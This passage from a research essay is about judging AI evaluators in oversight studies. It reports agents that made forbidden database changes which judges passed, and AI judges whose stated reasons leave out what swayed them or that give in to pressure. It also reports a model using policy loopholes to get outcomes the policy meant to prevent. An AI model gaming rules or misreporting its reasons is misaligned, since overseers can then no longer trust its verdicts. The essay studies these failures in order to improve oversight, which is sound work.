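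The new criterion was more forgiving because it counted an episode as compliant when the final state followed the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake. The greater leniency is therefore not a sign of carelessness. But settling on one reading did not remove the disagreement, so much of what remained probably came from borderline cases, other parts of the policy or mistakes.

A developer whose judge passed rule-breaking agents could easily use the kappa of 0.306 as an excuse, saying that even people can't agree about what the policy requires. This argument has some merit for policy compliance as a whole. Calling every episode compliant would have matched the final human labels at least as often as any of the study's four automatic evaluators did, and Im declines to rank the evaluators.

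Legitimate disagreement over interpretation does not explain the judge's errors on the clearest violations. In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent changed the database when the benchmark expected no change, and the final human label was that the change was wrong. The main judge, the small model GPT-4.1 mini, passed 10 or 11 of these episodes, depending on whether it had the policy and the full transcript. In 10 of the 11, both annotators had independently said the change was wrong before any discussion, and the judge passed all 10 in the main experiment, with or without the policy.

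The best defence of these approvals applies only to a judge without the policy, which might have taken success to mean that the customer got what they asked for. On that reading, cancelling the reservation was a success. But the judge that had the policy also passed all 11, and it is hard to see what the policy was for if granting a forbidden request counted as success.

There are only 11 episodes, and some may be repeated runs of the same task. Even if they were independent, passing all 11 would show with 95% confidence only that the judge passes more than about 76% of such violations. The annotators were Im and a colleague at the same company, so their agreement is less independent than agreement between outsiders would be.

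Im also reports that a simple rule, which compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one happened, caught all 11 cases. The rule was bound to catch them because Im used the same comparison to define them, so we can't infer much from this result about how the rule would do on other errors.

#### What one-sided errors and consistency show

The judge's mistakes were also heavily one-sided. On whether the agent had handled the task correctly, the judge wrongly passed an estimated 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%. People judged about 43% of episodes to be wrongly handled, and the judge passed roughly 92% of those. It agreed with the human labels 58.4% of the time, while passing every episode would have matched them 56.8% of the time.

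This pattern is strong evidence against random slips, which would have produced more wrong failures. But it does not by itself rule out interpretive disagreement, because different readings can also produce one-sided disagreement. Someone who reads "risks" as financial risks will accept both the all-risks summary and the finance-only one. Someone who reads it as all risks will reject the finance-only summary, so whenever the two disagree, the first reader will be the one who approves. An adjudicator still has to check whether the task supports the more permissive reading.

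When the judge assessed the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. Im rightly takes this consistency as evidence that the disagreement with the benchmark is not random fluctuation. However, a judge could be consistent because it had settled on a legitimate interpretation, because it had settled on a wrong one, or because it approved almost everything.

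By Im's counts, this judge passed about 96% of all episodes. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with that pass rate would agree about 90% of the time, so 98.2% agreement is less impressive than it looks. The judge was still more consistent than chance, but its consistency can't show whether the task supported its reading, or whether it had a reading at all.

#### Stronger judges and a stricter reading

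Im also tried two stronger models on the 120 labelled episodes. The table shows how each judge did with full transcripts. The 55 correct episodes are the ones people approved on all three questions.

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 9 | 4 |
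| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |

Giving a judge the policy is another way of changing the instruction. It made little difference to the two GPT-4.1 models, so a lack of information can't be the main reason they passed forbidden changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable reasoning model, caught all 11 violations when given the policy, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 correct episodes.

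Ambiguity is a more plausible explanation for some of these 40 rejections than for the forbidden changes that the other judges passed. The annotators had agreed to judge compliance by the final state, but a judge given only the policy could reasonably fail an agent that broke a rule and then corrected the mistake. The annotators themselves had no settled rule on this in their first round. If this explanation is right, the 40 episodes should contain many violations that the agent later corrected. Regrading them under the stricter reading could test this, although it would not show that GPT-5.6 Sol had used that reading.

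## Testing whether the judge used the reading

Suppose an adjudicator has established that "risks" can mean financial risks and that the finance-only summary passes under that reading. The adjudicator still has to find out whether the judge who approved the summary read the request that way. Asking the judge may not settle this, because people often explain a choice by working out afterward what would make it sensible. A judge who says "I took it to be about money" probably means it, but a judge who had only skimmed the page might say the same thing just as sincerely.

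### People defend choices they did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when those they mentioned afterwards are included. The researchers called this choice blindness.

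Some people explained their choice by citing a feature that only the swapped-in face had, which can't have been the reason for it. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, such as praising a smile when the face now in front of them was solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap scored them all for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between those that followed a swap and those for real choices. An adjudicator couldn't have told the two apart by how detailed or confident a reason sounded.

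Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found a similar effect when people rated AI answers rather than attractiveness. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, Wu asked them to justify their choice but showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One worker had preferred an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. Shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the worker praised its "specific and accurate information". The workers couldn't see the two answers side by side when justifying their choices, so these swaps were harder to notice than they would be for a judge with the whole file.

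Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, dispute the usual interpretation. In two experiments with 64 participants, pupils widened after swaps even when the person said nothing, and participants often noticed swaps without reporting them. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are reluctant to speak up and know their own choices better than earlier studies suggested. This may be right, but it doesn't help an adjudicator much, because someone who politely defends a choice they know they didn't make leaves the same record as someone who is fooled.

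If people can give an equally convincing reason for a choice they didn't make, a convincing reason is weak evidence of what produced a verdict. These experiments don't show that people's explanations are usually false, though. The reasons people gave when nobody had swapped anything may have been accurate.

### What AI judges leave out of their reasons

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models to choose the better of two responses and explain why. They labelled one response as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels and asked again. The responses stayed the same, so a judge that considered only their quality would have kept its verdict. The table gives the results for 100 pairs of creative writing. The middle column shows how much more often the judge chose the first response when it had the newer date.

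| AI judge | Shift towards the newer date | Reasons that mentioned the date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 points | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points | 1% |

On factual questions, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date in about half of their reasons, but the date still shifted their choices by more than 30 points. Both models are older, and current ones may be harder to sway. In a similar experiment, *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges attributed their verdicts to qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness. An adjudicator would have no reason to question such an explanation.

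*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it, and notes that a model may repeat a hint without using it. Marioriyad's judges may really have weighed clarity while the date made the final difference, in which case their reasons were incomplete rather than invented. An incomplete reason is still a problem for an adjudicator, because if swapping the dates reverses the verdict, the stated standard did not determine it.

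An AI judge asked about its verdict later may accept a false account of it. Wu told 15 AI judges, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the response they had rejected, and asked them to elaborate. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. However, the judges could reread their earlier reasoning in the conversation. When the conversation contained only the judge's choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly easier to mislead, though six still almost never accepted the claim.

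Pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu reported the judge's choice correctly but said the other response was much better, the typical judge gave in about 91% of the time. An adjudicator who asks an AI judge a leading question about a disputed verdict may therefore get the answer it suggests. Better evidence comes from what the judge wrote before anyone disputed the verdict, and from other verdicts in which the claimed reading would have been inconvenient.

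### Recording the reading before seeing the output

Researchers can show the judge only the request and ask for a note on what a good answer must contain, then lock the note before showing the output. If the judge wrote "the biggest ways we could lose money" and approves the finance-only summary, the disagreement with the lawyer is probably interpretive. A judge who wrote "anything serious, including privacy and reputation" can't easily claim the financial reading later.

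The note may be too vague to help. "Must state the main risks clearly" fits both readings. A judge may also notice the ambiguity only after seeing an output based on an unexpected reading of the request, and may have a good reason to change their mind. The study should let judges add a second note before they give a verdict, without deleting the first. Even a clear note doesn't prove that the judge followed it.

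Writing the note can also change how people judge. Someone who has just listed what a summary must contain will probably check it more carefully, so the study may overstate how reliable judges are in ordinary use. Researchers could ask a random half of the judges for notes and compare the two groups' error rates.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a related procedure with five small AI judges. Each judge compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither was really better. The judge first saw the paraphrases with false labels for their sources, one an AI language model and the other an older method. It gave a verdict, then saw the labels corrected. The table shows how often the judges changed their verdicts after the correction.

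| Procedure | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Verdict first, then a short explanation | 76–85% |
| Reasoning through set criteria, then a verdict | 76–82% |
| Notes with quotations, locked before scoring | 5–22% |

Having the judges reason through criteria made little difference unless they also had to commit to their notes. Part of that difference may arise because judges with locked notes usually called such pairs a tie when they saw no labels, which is the right answer and leaves less to revise. But judges who reasoned through criteria also called most of them ties, so this can't explain all of it. The judges wrote their notes after seeing the summaries, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the result only indirectly supports recording a reading in advance.

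### Recording the verdict before the reference answer

A study can also require the judge to submit a verdict, the reading behind it and a reason before anyone reveals the reference answer. The judge then can't choose a reading afterwards to explain away a disagreement with that answer. Because Khan and colleagues collected their judges' explanations this way, they found judges who had argued for one answer and accidentally selected the other.

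In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used a blind first choice to check a benchmark. They took experiment plans from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one flaw added to the method. Then 92 people with graduate-level training reviewed 210 of these pairs, one person per pair. For each pair, the reviewer first chose the sounder plan, or "unclear", without knowing which was the altered copy. The reviewer then saw the answer and the intended flaw, and judged the item valid if the flaw was real and made the original clearly better.

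| Blind first choice | Pairs | Valid | Ambiguous | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 123 | 114 (93%) | 9 | 0 |
| Altered plan | 73 | 46 (63%) | 14 | 13 |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 (43%) | 4 | 4 |

The blind choice predicted the final verdict well, but the same reviewer made both judgments. Reviewers who had picked the original could call the item valid without changing their minds, while those who had picked the altered plan had to admit a mistake or find fault with the item. A second reviewer who hadn't seen the first reviewer's choice would be a more independent check.

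In all, 166 reviewers agreed that the flaw was real and serious, but only 114 of them had picked the original beforehand. The other 52 may have recognised something they had missed, or they may have deferred to the official answer, as people often do with labels they are shown. Without the blind choice, a reader would have no way to tell them from reviewers who saw the problem unaided. (The reviewers' 59% success rate is not a fair measure of human ability, because Ebadian and colleagues deliberately chose many hard pairs. On the other hand, reviewers knew that one plan in each pair had been altered, and could see the differences highlighted.)

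Recording a reason early rules out only the excuses prompted by the reference answer. A judge can approve a summary on a general impression and think of a reason seconds later, long before seeing the lawyer's verdict. The people in the face experiment explained their choices immediately.

### Applying the reading to other outputs

If a judge really read "risks" as financial risks, that reading should have affected other verdicts too, including some where it required the judge to reject an output. The adjudicator can look for outputs on which the claimed reading and other plausible readings would lead to different verdicts. The table shows three summaries of similar contracts and the verdicts expected from a careful financial reader, a careful broad reader and someone who skims.

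| Summary | Financial reader | Broad reader | Skimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers only the financial risks | Approves | Rejects | Approves |
| Leaves out a major penalty to make room for a worse privacy problem | Rejects | Approves | Approves |
| Leaves out a ruinous indemnity | Rejects | Rejects | Approves |

Only the second and third summaries distinguish the financial reader from the skimmer. Suppose a financial reader would reject the second summary 90% of the time and a skimmer 20% of the time. One rejection multiplies the odds that the judge was a financial reader by 4.5, and two independent rejections of such summaries multiply them by about 20. Approval of another finance-only summary is very weak evidence. If financial readers approve these summaries 95% of the time and skimmers 80%, one approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. These rates are invented, but they show why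 the adjudicator should look for cases that count against the reading.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of AI explanations, gives some support for testing what a reason implies. Three AI judges rated explanations of why a request had been denied. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5, but these ratings barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, scoring 0.54 to 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges also rated whether changing exactly the facts that an explanation named would get the request allowed. One judge, Luna, scored about 0.97 at identifying the explanations for which it would. A judge's reason may likewise be easier to assess if the adjudicator asks what else it would require the judge to approve or reject.

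Researchers can test an AI judge's consistency by changing the order in which outputs appear. Ebadian and colleagues gave AI models each pair of experiment plans in both orders. In one example, a model objected that a plan's exclusion of certain failures "raises a red flag". With the order reversed, it praised the same exclusion for solving the problem.

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original plan in exactly one of the two orders on 871 of the 1,858 pairs. In 92% of those cases, an AI grader found that the model's reasoning had identified the inserted flaw and correctly explained why it mattered. So the model could recognise the flaw in one order and still prefer the flawed plan in the other. An adjudicator who saw only the wrong verdict might mistake its argument for a legitimate view of what makes an experiment sound. The stronger Opus 5 was more consistent, choosing the original in both orders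 77.9% of the time.

A judge who knows about the dispute can fake consistency more easily. After defending an approval by saying "I took it to be about money," the judge may apply that reading carefully from then on. The adjudicator should therefore use verdicts from before the dispute or mix the test summaries in with ordinary work. In a similar test, Choi and colleagues swapped the tax rates attached to two readings of a rule and found that some models switched readings.

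The test can also be too strict. A judge might reasonably read one manager's request as financial and another's as broader, because the managers do different jobs. Even a judge with a settled reading will sometimes misapply it. The test needs several comparable verdicts from the same judge, which many studies don't have.

### Reviewing the reason later

People tend to be more critical of an argument when they think it is someone else's. In two experiments, psychologists had people write arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and then evaluate arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% rejected their own argument in one experiment and 58% in the other, and they were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong. But about half the participants did notice, according to Discover Magazine's *The Selective Laziness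 of Reasoning*. The researchers excluded these participants, who tended to have done well on the problems.

A study can use this tendency by mixing a judge's reasons with other people's, removing the names and asking the judge to review them weeks later. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did this in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators labelled 500 items by deciding whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither (neutral), and wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels. At least a month later, each annotator reviewed all the explanations with the names removed, giving 7,732 judgements, though annotators may have recognised some of their own.

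A label counts as an error if none of its explanations keeps the support of the person who wrote it. By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. (Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors on 188 items. That figure must use a looser criterion, since 129 labels can't be spread over 188 items. It probably includes items where annotators rejected only some of the explanations for a label.)

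#### Errors the author still believes

Annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations, while a majority of the other three annotators upheld only 82.8%. For neutral labels, the published counts imply that the other annotators rejected 118 explanations, and that the annotators who wrote them still stood by 92. Under the definition, a label isn't an error if the annotator who gave it still believes the reason. Likewise, a judge who doesn't understand what an unlimited indemnity is will probably be as happy next month as today with the summary that omits it.

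The other annotators aren't always right. One text said that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the statement was that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator marked this as a contradiction because the text said 5 or 6 cents. The annotator later rightly rejected this reason, since a minimum price doesn't rule out a higher one, but two of the other three annotators accepted it.

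The review also tests something slightly different from what an adjudicator needs to know. An annotator who rejects their own reason gives good evidence against the label, but one who upholds it shows only that they still find it convincing, not that it led them to choose the label. The explanations were written at the time of labelling, but an annotator could have rationalised a hasty choice on the spot. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses the same data, nonetheless describes the explanations as capturing reasoning at that time rather than "retrospective rationalization".

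#### What AI-written explanations change

Two rounds of expert annotation are expensive. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had four AI models do both rounds on the same 500 items. The models wrote explanations for each possible label, but could decline if a label had no reasonable defence. They then scored their own explanations.

Three of the four models gave reasons for all three labels on every item, while the human annotators had defended 1.76 labels per item on average. This illustrates a problem for adjudicators, since someone who looks for a reason for any verdict will usually find one. The models rejected about a quarter to a third of their explanations on review, but in most set-ups they still accepted more than two labels per item, compared with 1.5 for the human annotators.

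Zuo and colleagues also tested whether low scores identified the errors that the human annotators had found in their own work. They used average precision, which is high when a ranking puts the real errors near the top. The best set-up scored 26.8, compared with 14.7 for a random ranking. In the original study, the other annotators' judgements scored 46.5. Part of the gap may come from the test, because it counts a correctly flagged error as a false alarm if the annotator still believes the label. On one measure, though, small models predicted people's labels better after training on data without the labels the AI had rejected than on data without the labels people had rejected themselves.

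AI-written explanations may therefore help to find labels with no good defence, including some that the people who chose them would stand by. But the models wrote explanations for every possible label, whether or not anyone had chosen it, so they can't show why a person chose a particular one. An adjudicator who used this method on the manager's request might learn that the finance-only summary has a good defence, but not whether the judge had that defence in mind.

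### The legal rule against reasons supplied later

US courts have a well-developed rule for a similar problem. They uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. In SEC v. Chenery (1943), managers of a utility company had bought shares during its reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped them from converting those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The Commission said it was applying principles that courts had already established. The Supreme Court found that those principles didn't support the order, and refused to uphold it on grounds the Commission had not relied on.

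The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience and the purposes of the statute. In 1947 the Court upheld the new decision. The rule therefore lets an agency reach the same conclusion for a better reason, but the agency has to make the decision again on that basis.

In the later case Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), the Court refused to accept lawyers' late justifications for a decision to drop a car safety requirement. In Department of Homeland Security v. Regents (2020), it refused to consider new reasons in a memo that the department's head had written nine months after the decision to end a programme for young immigrants. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed on this point, arguing that the rule was meant for lawyers' arguments in court and not for an agency's own later explanation. For judges of AI outputs, the stricter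 version of the rule seems better, because the choice-blindness experiments suggest that a late reason deserves caution even when it comes from the person who made the choice.

A reason given at the time can also be false. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the government said it wanted to ask about citizenship on the census to help enforce voting rights. The Court compared this explanation with the record of how officials had reached the decision and concluded that the explanation was contrived. An adjudicator can likewise compare the judge's recorded reason with the judge's notes and other verdicts.

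#### A decision can be right for another reason

The main objection to the rule is that a decision may be correct even if the stated reason is bad, and sending it back then wastes time. US law accepts this objection in some situations. A court need not return a decision to an agency if the law would have required the same result. An appeal court can also uphold a correct result that a lower court reached for the wrong reason.

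The 1943 Chenery decision explains the difference. An appeal court can settle a question of law itself, so it can substitute a better reason for the lower court's. But Congress gave certain policy choices to the agency, and a court that supplied its own reason for one would be making that choice itself. Whether a substitute reason is acceptable therefore depends on the purpose of the review.

The same is true in oversight studies, as with the judge who understood the request to cover every kind of risk but skimmed the finance-only summary and approved it. The financial reading is enough to defend the summary as an acceptable answer to the manager's request, no matter who thought of it, so a developer could reasonably keep the summary in the training data. But that reading is irrelevant to whether this judge can be trusted with the next summary, because the judge didn't use it and won't have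 it as a safeguard next time.

The researchers should therefore record two results for this disagreement, an acceptable output and a judge error, instead of a single entry for "interpretive disagreement".

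## How strict the rule for excusing judges should be

A judge might read the manager's request as a question about money and approve the finance-only summary for that reason, without writing that interpretation down. An adjudicator who demands proof of all three conditions will record a judge error. A stricter standard of proof excuses fewer real errors, but it also wrongly blames more judges in this way. As a result, researchers may choose a worse judge, and a developer who trains on the corrected verdicts may penalise good work.

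### Raters who find two answers reasonable

Researchers usually choose between AI judges by comparing each judge's ratings with those of people who had to pick one rating per item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this forced choice and shows that it can lead researchers to select the wrong judge. A rater who thinks a comment could reasonably count as either toxic or not toxic still has to pick one. A person and an AI judge may both see the two possibilities but pick differently, and the comparison then counts the difference against the judge.

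Their alternative is to have each rater tick every rating they find reasonable, which gives a "response set". The table shows two invented groups of raters judging the same comment. In the first group, raters who find both ratings reasonable split evenly when they have to pick one.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 45% | 60% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 25% | 40% |
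| Both are reasonable | 30% | 0% |
| Pick "toxic" under forced choice | 60% | 60% |
| Tick "toxic" in a response set | 75% | 60% |

The groups look identical under forced choice. But suppose a website removes any comment that at least 70% of raters could reasonably call toxic. It would remove this comment based on the first group's response sets and keep it based on the second's. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can work out the response sets from forced choices only if the task tells raters what to do when several ratings fit, for instance by offering a clearly defined "maybe".

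They tested nine commercial AI models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judge that looked best under forced choice performed up to 31% worse in use than the one their own method selected, though on some tasks both approaches picked the same judge. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, the judge that best matched people's decisions when rating toxic comments came seventh under forced choice. The judge that came first was 30% less consistent with those decisions.

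These results depend on an assumption about how often a person who picked the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. (In the first group above, the value is 15 out of 40, or 0.375.) Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values because the existing datasets contained only forced choices and they did not collect response sets from human raters. They could measure the value for the AI judges, and it ran from 0.1 to 0.53 on one task, rating how fluent a text was. When they assumed a value for people below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as theirs. Forced choice therefore does harm where people often see two reasonable answers, but nobody yet knows how often they do on these tasks. Finding out should take little work, since about 100 items rated both ways were enough in the simulations to correct the rest of a dataset almost completely.

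#### How response sets can hide mistakes

A rating that someone finds reasonable may still be wrong. Suppose ten raters assess the summary that leaves out the ruinous indemnity. Six find the clause on page 40 and tick only "not acceptable", while four miss it and tick "acceptable". A majority vote would count a judge's approval as an error. If researchers instead accept any rating that at least 30% of raters find reasonable, the same approval counts as legitimate, even though all ten raters read the request the same way.

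In notes published with the code for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the researchers argue that careless response sets barely affect the ranking of judges, because the raters' mistakes are the same whichever judge they are compared with. This may not hold if one judge tends to miss the same clauses as the raters, since that judge would get credit for sharing their mistakes. The researchers also say that measuring a judge's absolute performance still requires attention checks and a model of rater error. People running oversight studies usually want the absolute error rate, so they need both.

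Researchers could also ask raters to write down the interpretation behind each rating they tick. The four who missed the indemnity would have no second interpretation to offer, only a claim that the page covered the main risks, and a lawyer could check that claim against the contract. This safeguard is even more necessary for AI raters, because three of the four models in the study by Zuo and colleagues produced reasons for every possible label on every item.

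### When the reference answer is in doubt

A strict adjudicator also has to trust the reference answers, and on hard questions these can often be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions for testing AI models. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that published research directly contradicted. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) give lower figures from their own audits in *Humanity's Last Exam*.

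| Figure | Questions | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | Chemistry and biology, text only | Answers that conflict with published evidence, according to FutureHouse |
| 15.4% | A sample of the whole public set | Expert disagreement, after question writers could reply |
| 18% | Biology, chemistry and health | Expert disagreement, with several reviewers and replies from the writers |
| 25% | The same biology, chemistry and health questions | Questions to which at least one reviewer objected |

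None of these figures is simply a rate of wrong answers, because an answer can conflict with one paper and agree with another, and an expert can object to a correct answer. The last two figures come from the same questions, so the seven points between them reflect only the rule for settling disputes. The remaining difference between 25% and 29% could easily come from different subjects, different reviewers or chance.

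Phan and colleagues defend the more demanding rule on the grounds that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decisive source, such as a paper several decades old, that the others had missed. This is a good argument against flagging a question on a single objection. But their procedure also gave the question writers a say, and they had reason to defend their work because the organisers had offered prizes of $500 to $5,000 for the best 550 questions and co-authorship for any accepted question. We can't tell from the published figures how many of the seven points were reviewers' mistakes and how many were real faults that a writer managed to explain away.

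Some of the disputes depend on how the question is read. One question is which of several foods adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, and the given answer is nectar. FutureHouse could find no source for this. The question's writer had claimed that several papers record it, but had also pointed out that many of the other options were species from New Zealand, where there are no snakeflies. Phan and colleagues say some questions were meant as requests for the most plausible option on the list. If this was one of them, nectar may be the right answer even without a source, but if the question is about the scientific record, the answer needs one.

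The way the organisers collected questions probably made wrong reference answers more common. They sent a question to human reviewers only if leading AI models had failed it, and a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 questions reached reviewers. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer and all of those had reached reviewers, they would have made up 27% of the questions reviewers received. The reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

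Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, later reviewed all 2,500 questions. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions included fixes to explanations and formatting, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. On questions where the original problem or answer was faulty, the accuracy of eight AI models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. Some of that rise may be circular, because reviewers consulted AI-generated solutions while making corrections, though experts made the final decisions.

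Even the lowest of these figures is a problem for an oversight study. If every disputed reference answer in the 15.4% were wrong, a judge who knew all the right answers would still appear wrong on about two questions in 13. These cases wouldn't be interpretive disagreements either, since the judge read the question as everyone else did. The researchers should correct the reference answers and recompute the result.

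### A solution nobody expected

Sometimes a solution fails because the writer of the reference answer did not think of it. τ²-bench, much like the benchmark Im used, tests AI agents on simulated customer service. In one airline task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy forbids, and the reference answer is to refuse. But the policy lets any passenger change cabin, and lets passengers in higher cabins change flights, so Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer first and then changed the flight. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

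Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes the solution as "insightful (and legitimate)". But in the technical report that accompanied the model, Anthropic calls it a loophole that led to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". The report also describes a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one on the grounds that this was not a modification.

There is a strong case for the upgrade under the three conditions for a defensible reading. The policy explicitly allowed each step, the model stated its reading in its reasoning before acting, and the action followed from that reading. The rule's purpose is less certain. If the airline wanted customers to pay more for flexibility, an upgrade at full price serves that purpose. It is much harder to defend moving the customer back to the cheaper cabin after changing the flight, as the model sometimes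 did, or the idea that cancelling and rebooking doesn't modify anything. An adjudicator who gave all three the same label would be too strict about the upgrade or too lenient about the other two.

Anthropic also found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent every route to a modification. This supports the view that the original wording was at least partly responsible. The company then corrected several faults in the airline tasks, including the loopholes, with these results:

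| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level, and both were well ahead of the older Opus 4.1. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5 leads by about ten points, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 are level. Scoring every unexpected solution as a failure can therefore hide real differences. But the company that made the corrections was evaluating its own models, and it has not published how many points came from the loopholes alone. It submitted the fixes to the benchmark's developers and advised against using the original airline section to compare models.

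### Weighing the two mistakes

An adjudicator can't avoid both mistakes, so the rule should depend on how bad each one is. Let *M* be the cost of excusing a real error and *B* the cost of blaming a judge for a legitimate verdict. If *q* is the probability that the verdict is legitimate, excusing it has an expected cost of (1 − q)M, and blaming the judge has an expected cost of qB. Excusing is the better choice when

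(1 − q)M < qB, which is the same as q > M ÷ (M + B)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.8 if missing an error is four times as bad as wrongly blaming a judge.

The probability should start from how common legitimate verdicts are among disputes of this type. In the example from the discussion of error rates, 80 of the 200 disagreements were legitimate and 120 were errors, so the starting odds that a verdict is legitimate are 80 to 120, a probability of 0.4. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the verdict is legitimate than if it is an error.

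Suppose a plausible reason offered after the dispute began has a ratio of only 1.2, because judges can nearly always find such a reason. Suppose the ratio is 3 when independent readers reach the judge's reading unprompted, and 4 when the judge logged the reading before seeing the output. These values are invented, but they follow the pattern of the evidence on each test.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the verdict is legitimate |
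|---|---|---|
| None | 80 to 120 | 0.40 |
| Late but plausible reason | 96 to 120 | 0.44 |
| Independent readers | 240 to 120 | 0.67 |
| Reading logged beforehand | 320 to 120 | 0.73 |
| Independent readers and logged reading | 960 to 120 | 0.89 |

With a threshold of 0.8, only the case in the last row justifies excusing the judge. The late reason would be enough only if missing an error were less than 0.8 times as bad as wrongly blaming the judge. None of this applies to an output that fails under every reading the task supports.

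The last row multiplies 3 by 4, which assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the verdict was legitimate. They may not be, because if the financial reading is the obvious one, the independent readers will mention it and a careless judge will probably have logged it too. Once the readers have mentioned it, the logged note needs a ratio of at least 2 for the probability to reach the threshold. If the ratio is only 1.5, the probability is 0.75, and the judge should not be excused.

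Training can also change the starting odds. If it doubled the number of errors in the example without adding legitimate disagreements, the odds would start at 80 to 240. The same two pieces of evidence would then give exactly 0.8, so if either were any weaker, the judge would not be excused.

#### Why a threshold is not enough

A threshold of 0.8 means blaming some judges whose verdicts were probably legitimate. In the fourth row of the table, about 73% of the judges blamed would have done nothing wrong. This can still be the right decision in a single case when missed errors have serious consequences, but it gives a badly biased estimate of the error rate. If the verdict in each of 30 disputes had a 0.73 probability of being legitimate, the rule would record 30 judge errors, while the expected number is about eight. To estimate the error rate, researchers should add up the probabilities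 of error instead of counting the decisions to blame a judge.

A third option is to leave the case unresolved. Suppose this is half as bad as wrongful blame, perhaps because someone has to investigate further. If *M* is still four times *B*, the best rule is to excuse the judge above 0.875, record an error below 0.5, and leave cases in between unresolved. The late reason still doesn't excuse the judge, and the combined evidence still does, but the two middle cases no longer lead to blame on weak grounds.

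This approach lets people who built the judge decide, after seeing the results, that missed errors aren't so bad. Researchers should therefore set *M* and *B* before adjudication starts, and explain their choices in terms of what the judge will be used for. A judge that will decide whether a safety test is sound probably needs a higher threshold than one that ranks holiday itineraries.

### Testing the adjudicators

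The starting odds of 80 to 120 were part of an invented example. In a real study, researchers would have to estimate how many disputes are errors, which they can do by testing the adjudicators. They mix in disputes whose correct classification they already know, without telling the adjudicators which ones these are. The share of known errors that adjudicators excuse is an estimate of *s*, the excusal rate, and the share of known legitimate disagreements that they excuse is an estimate of *t*.

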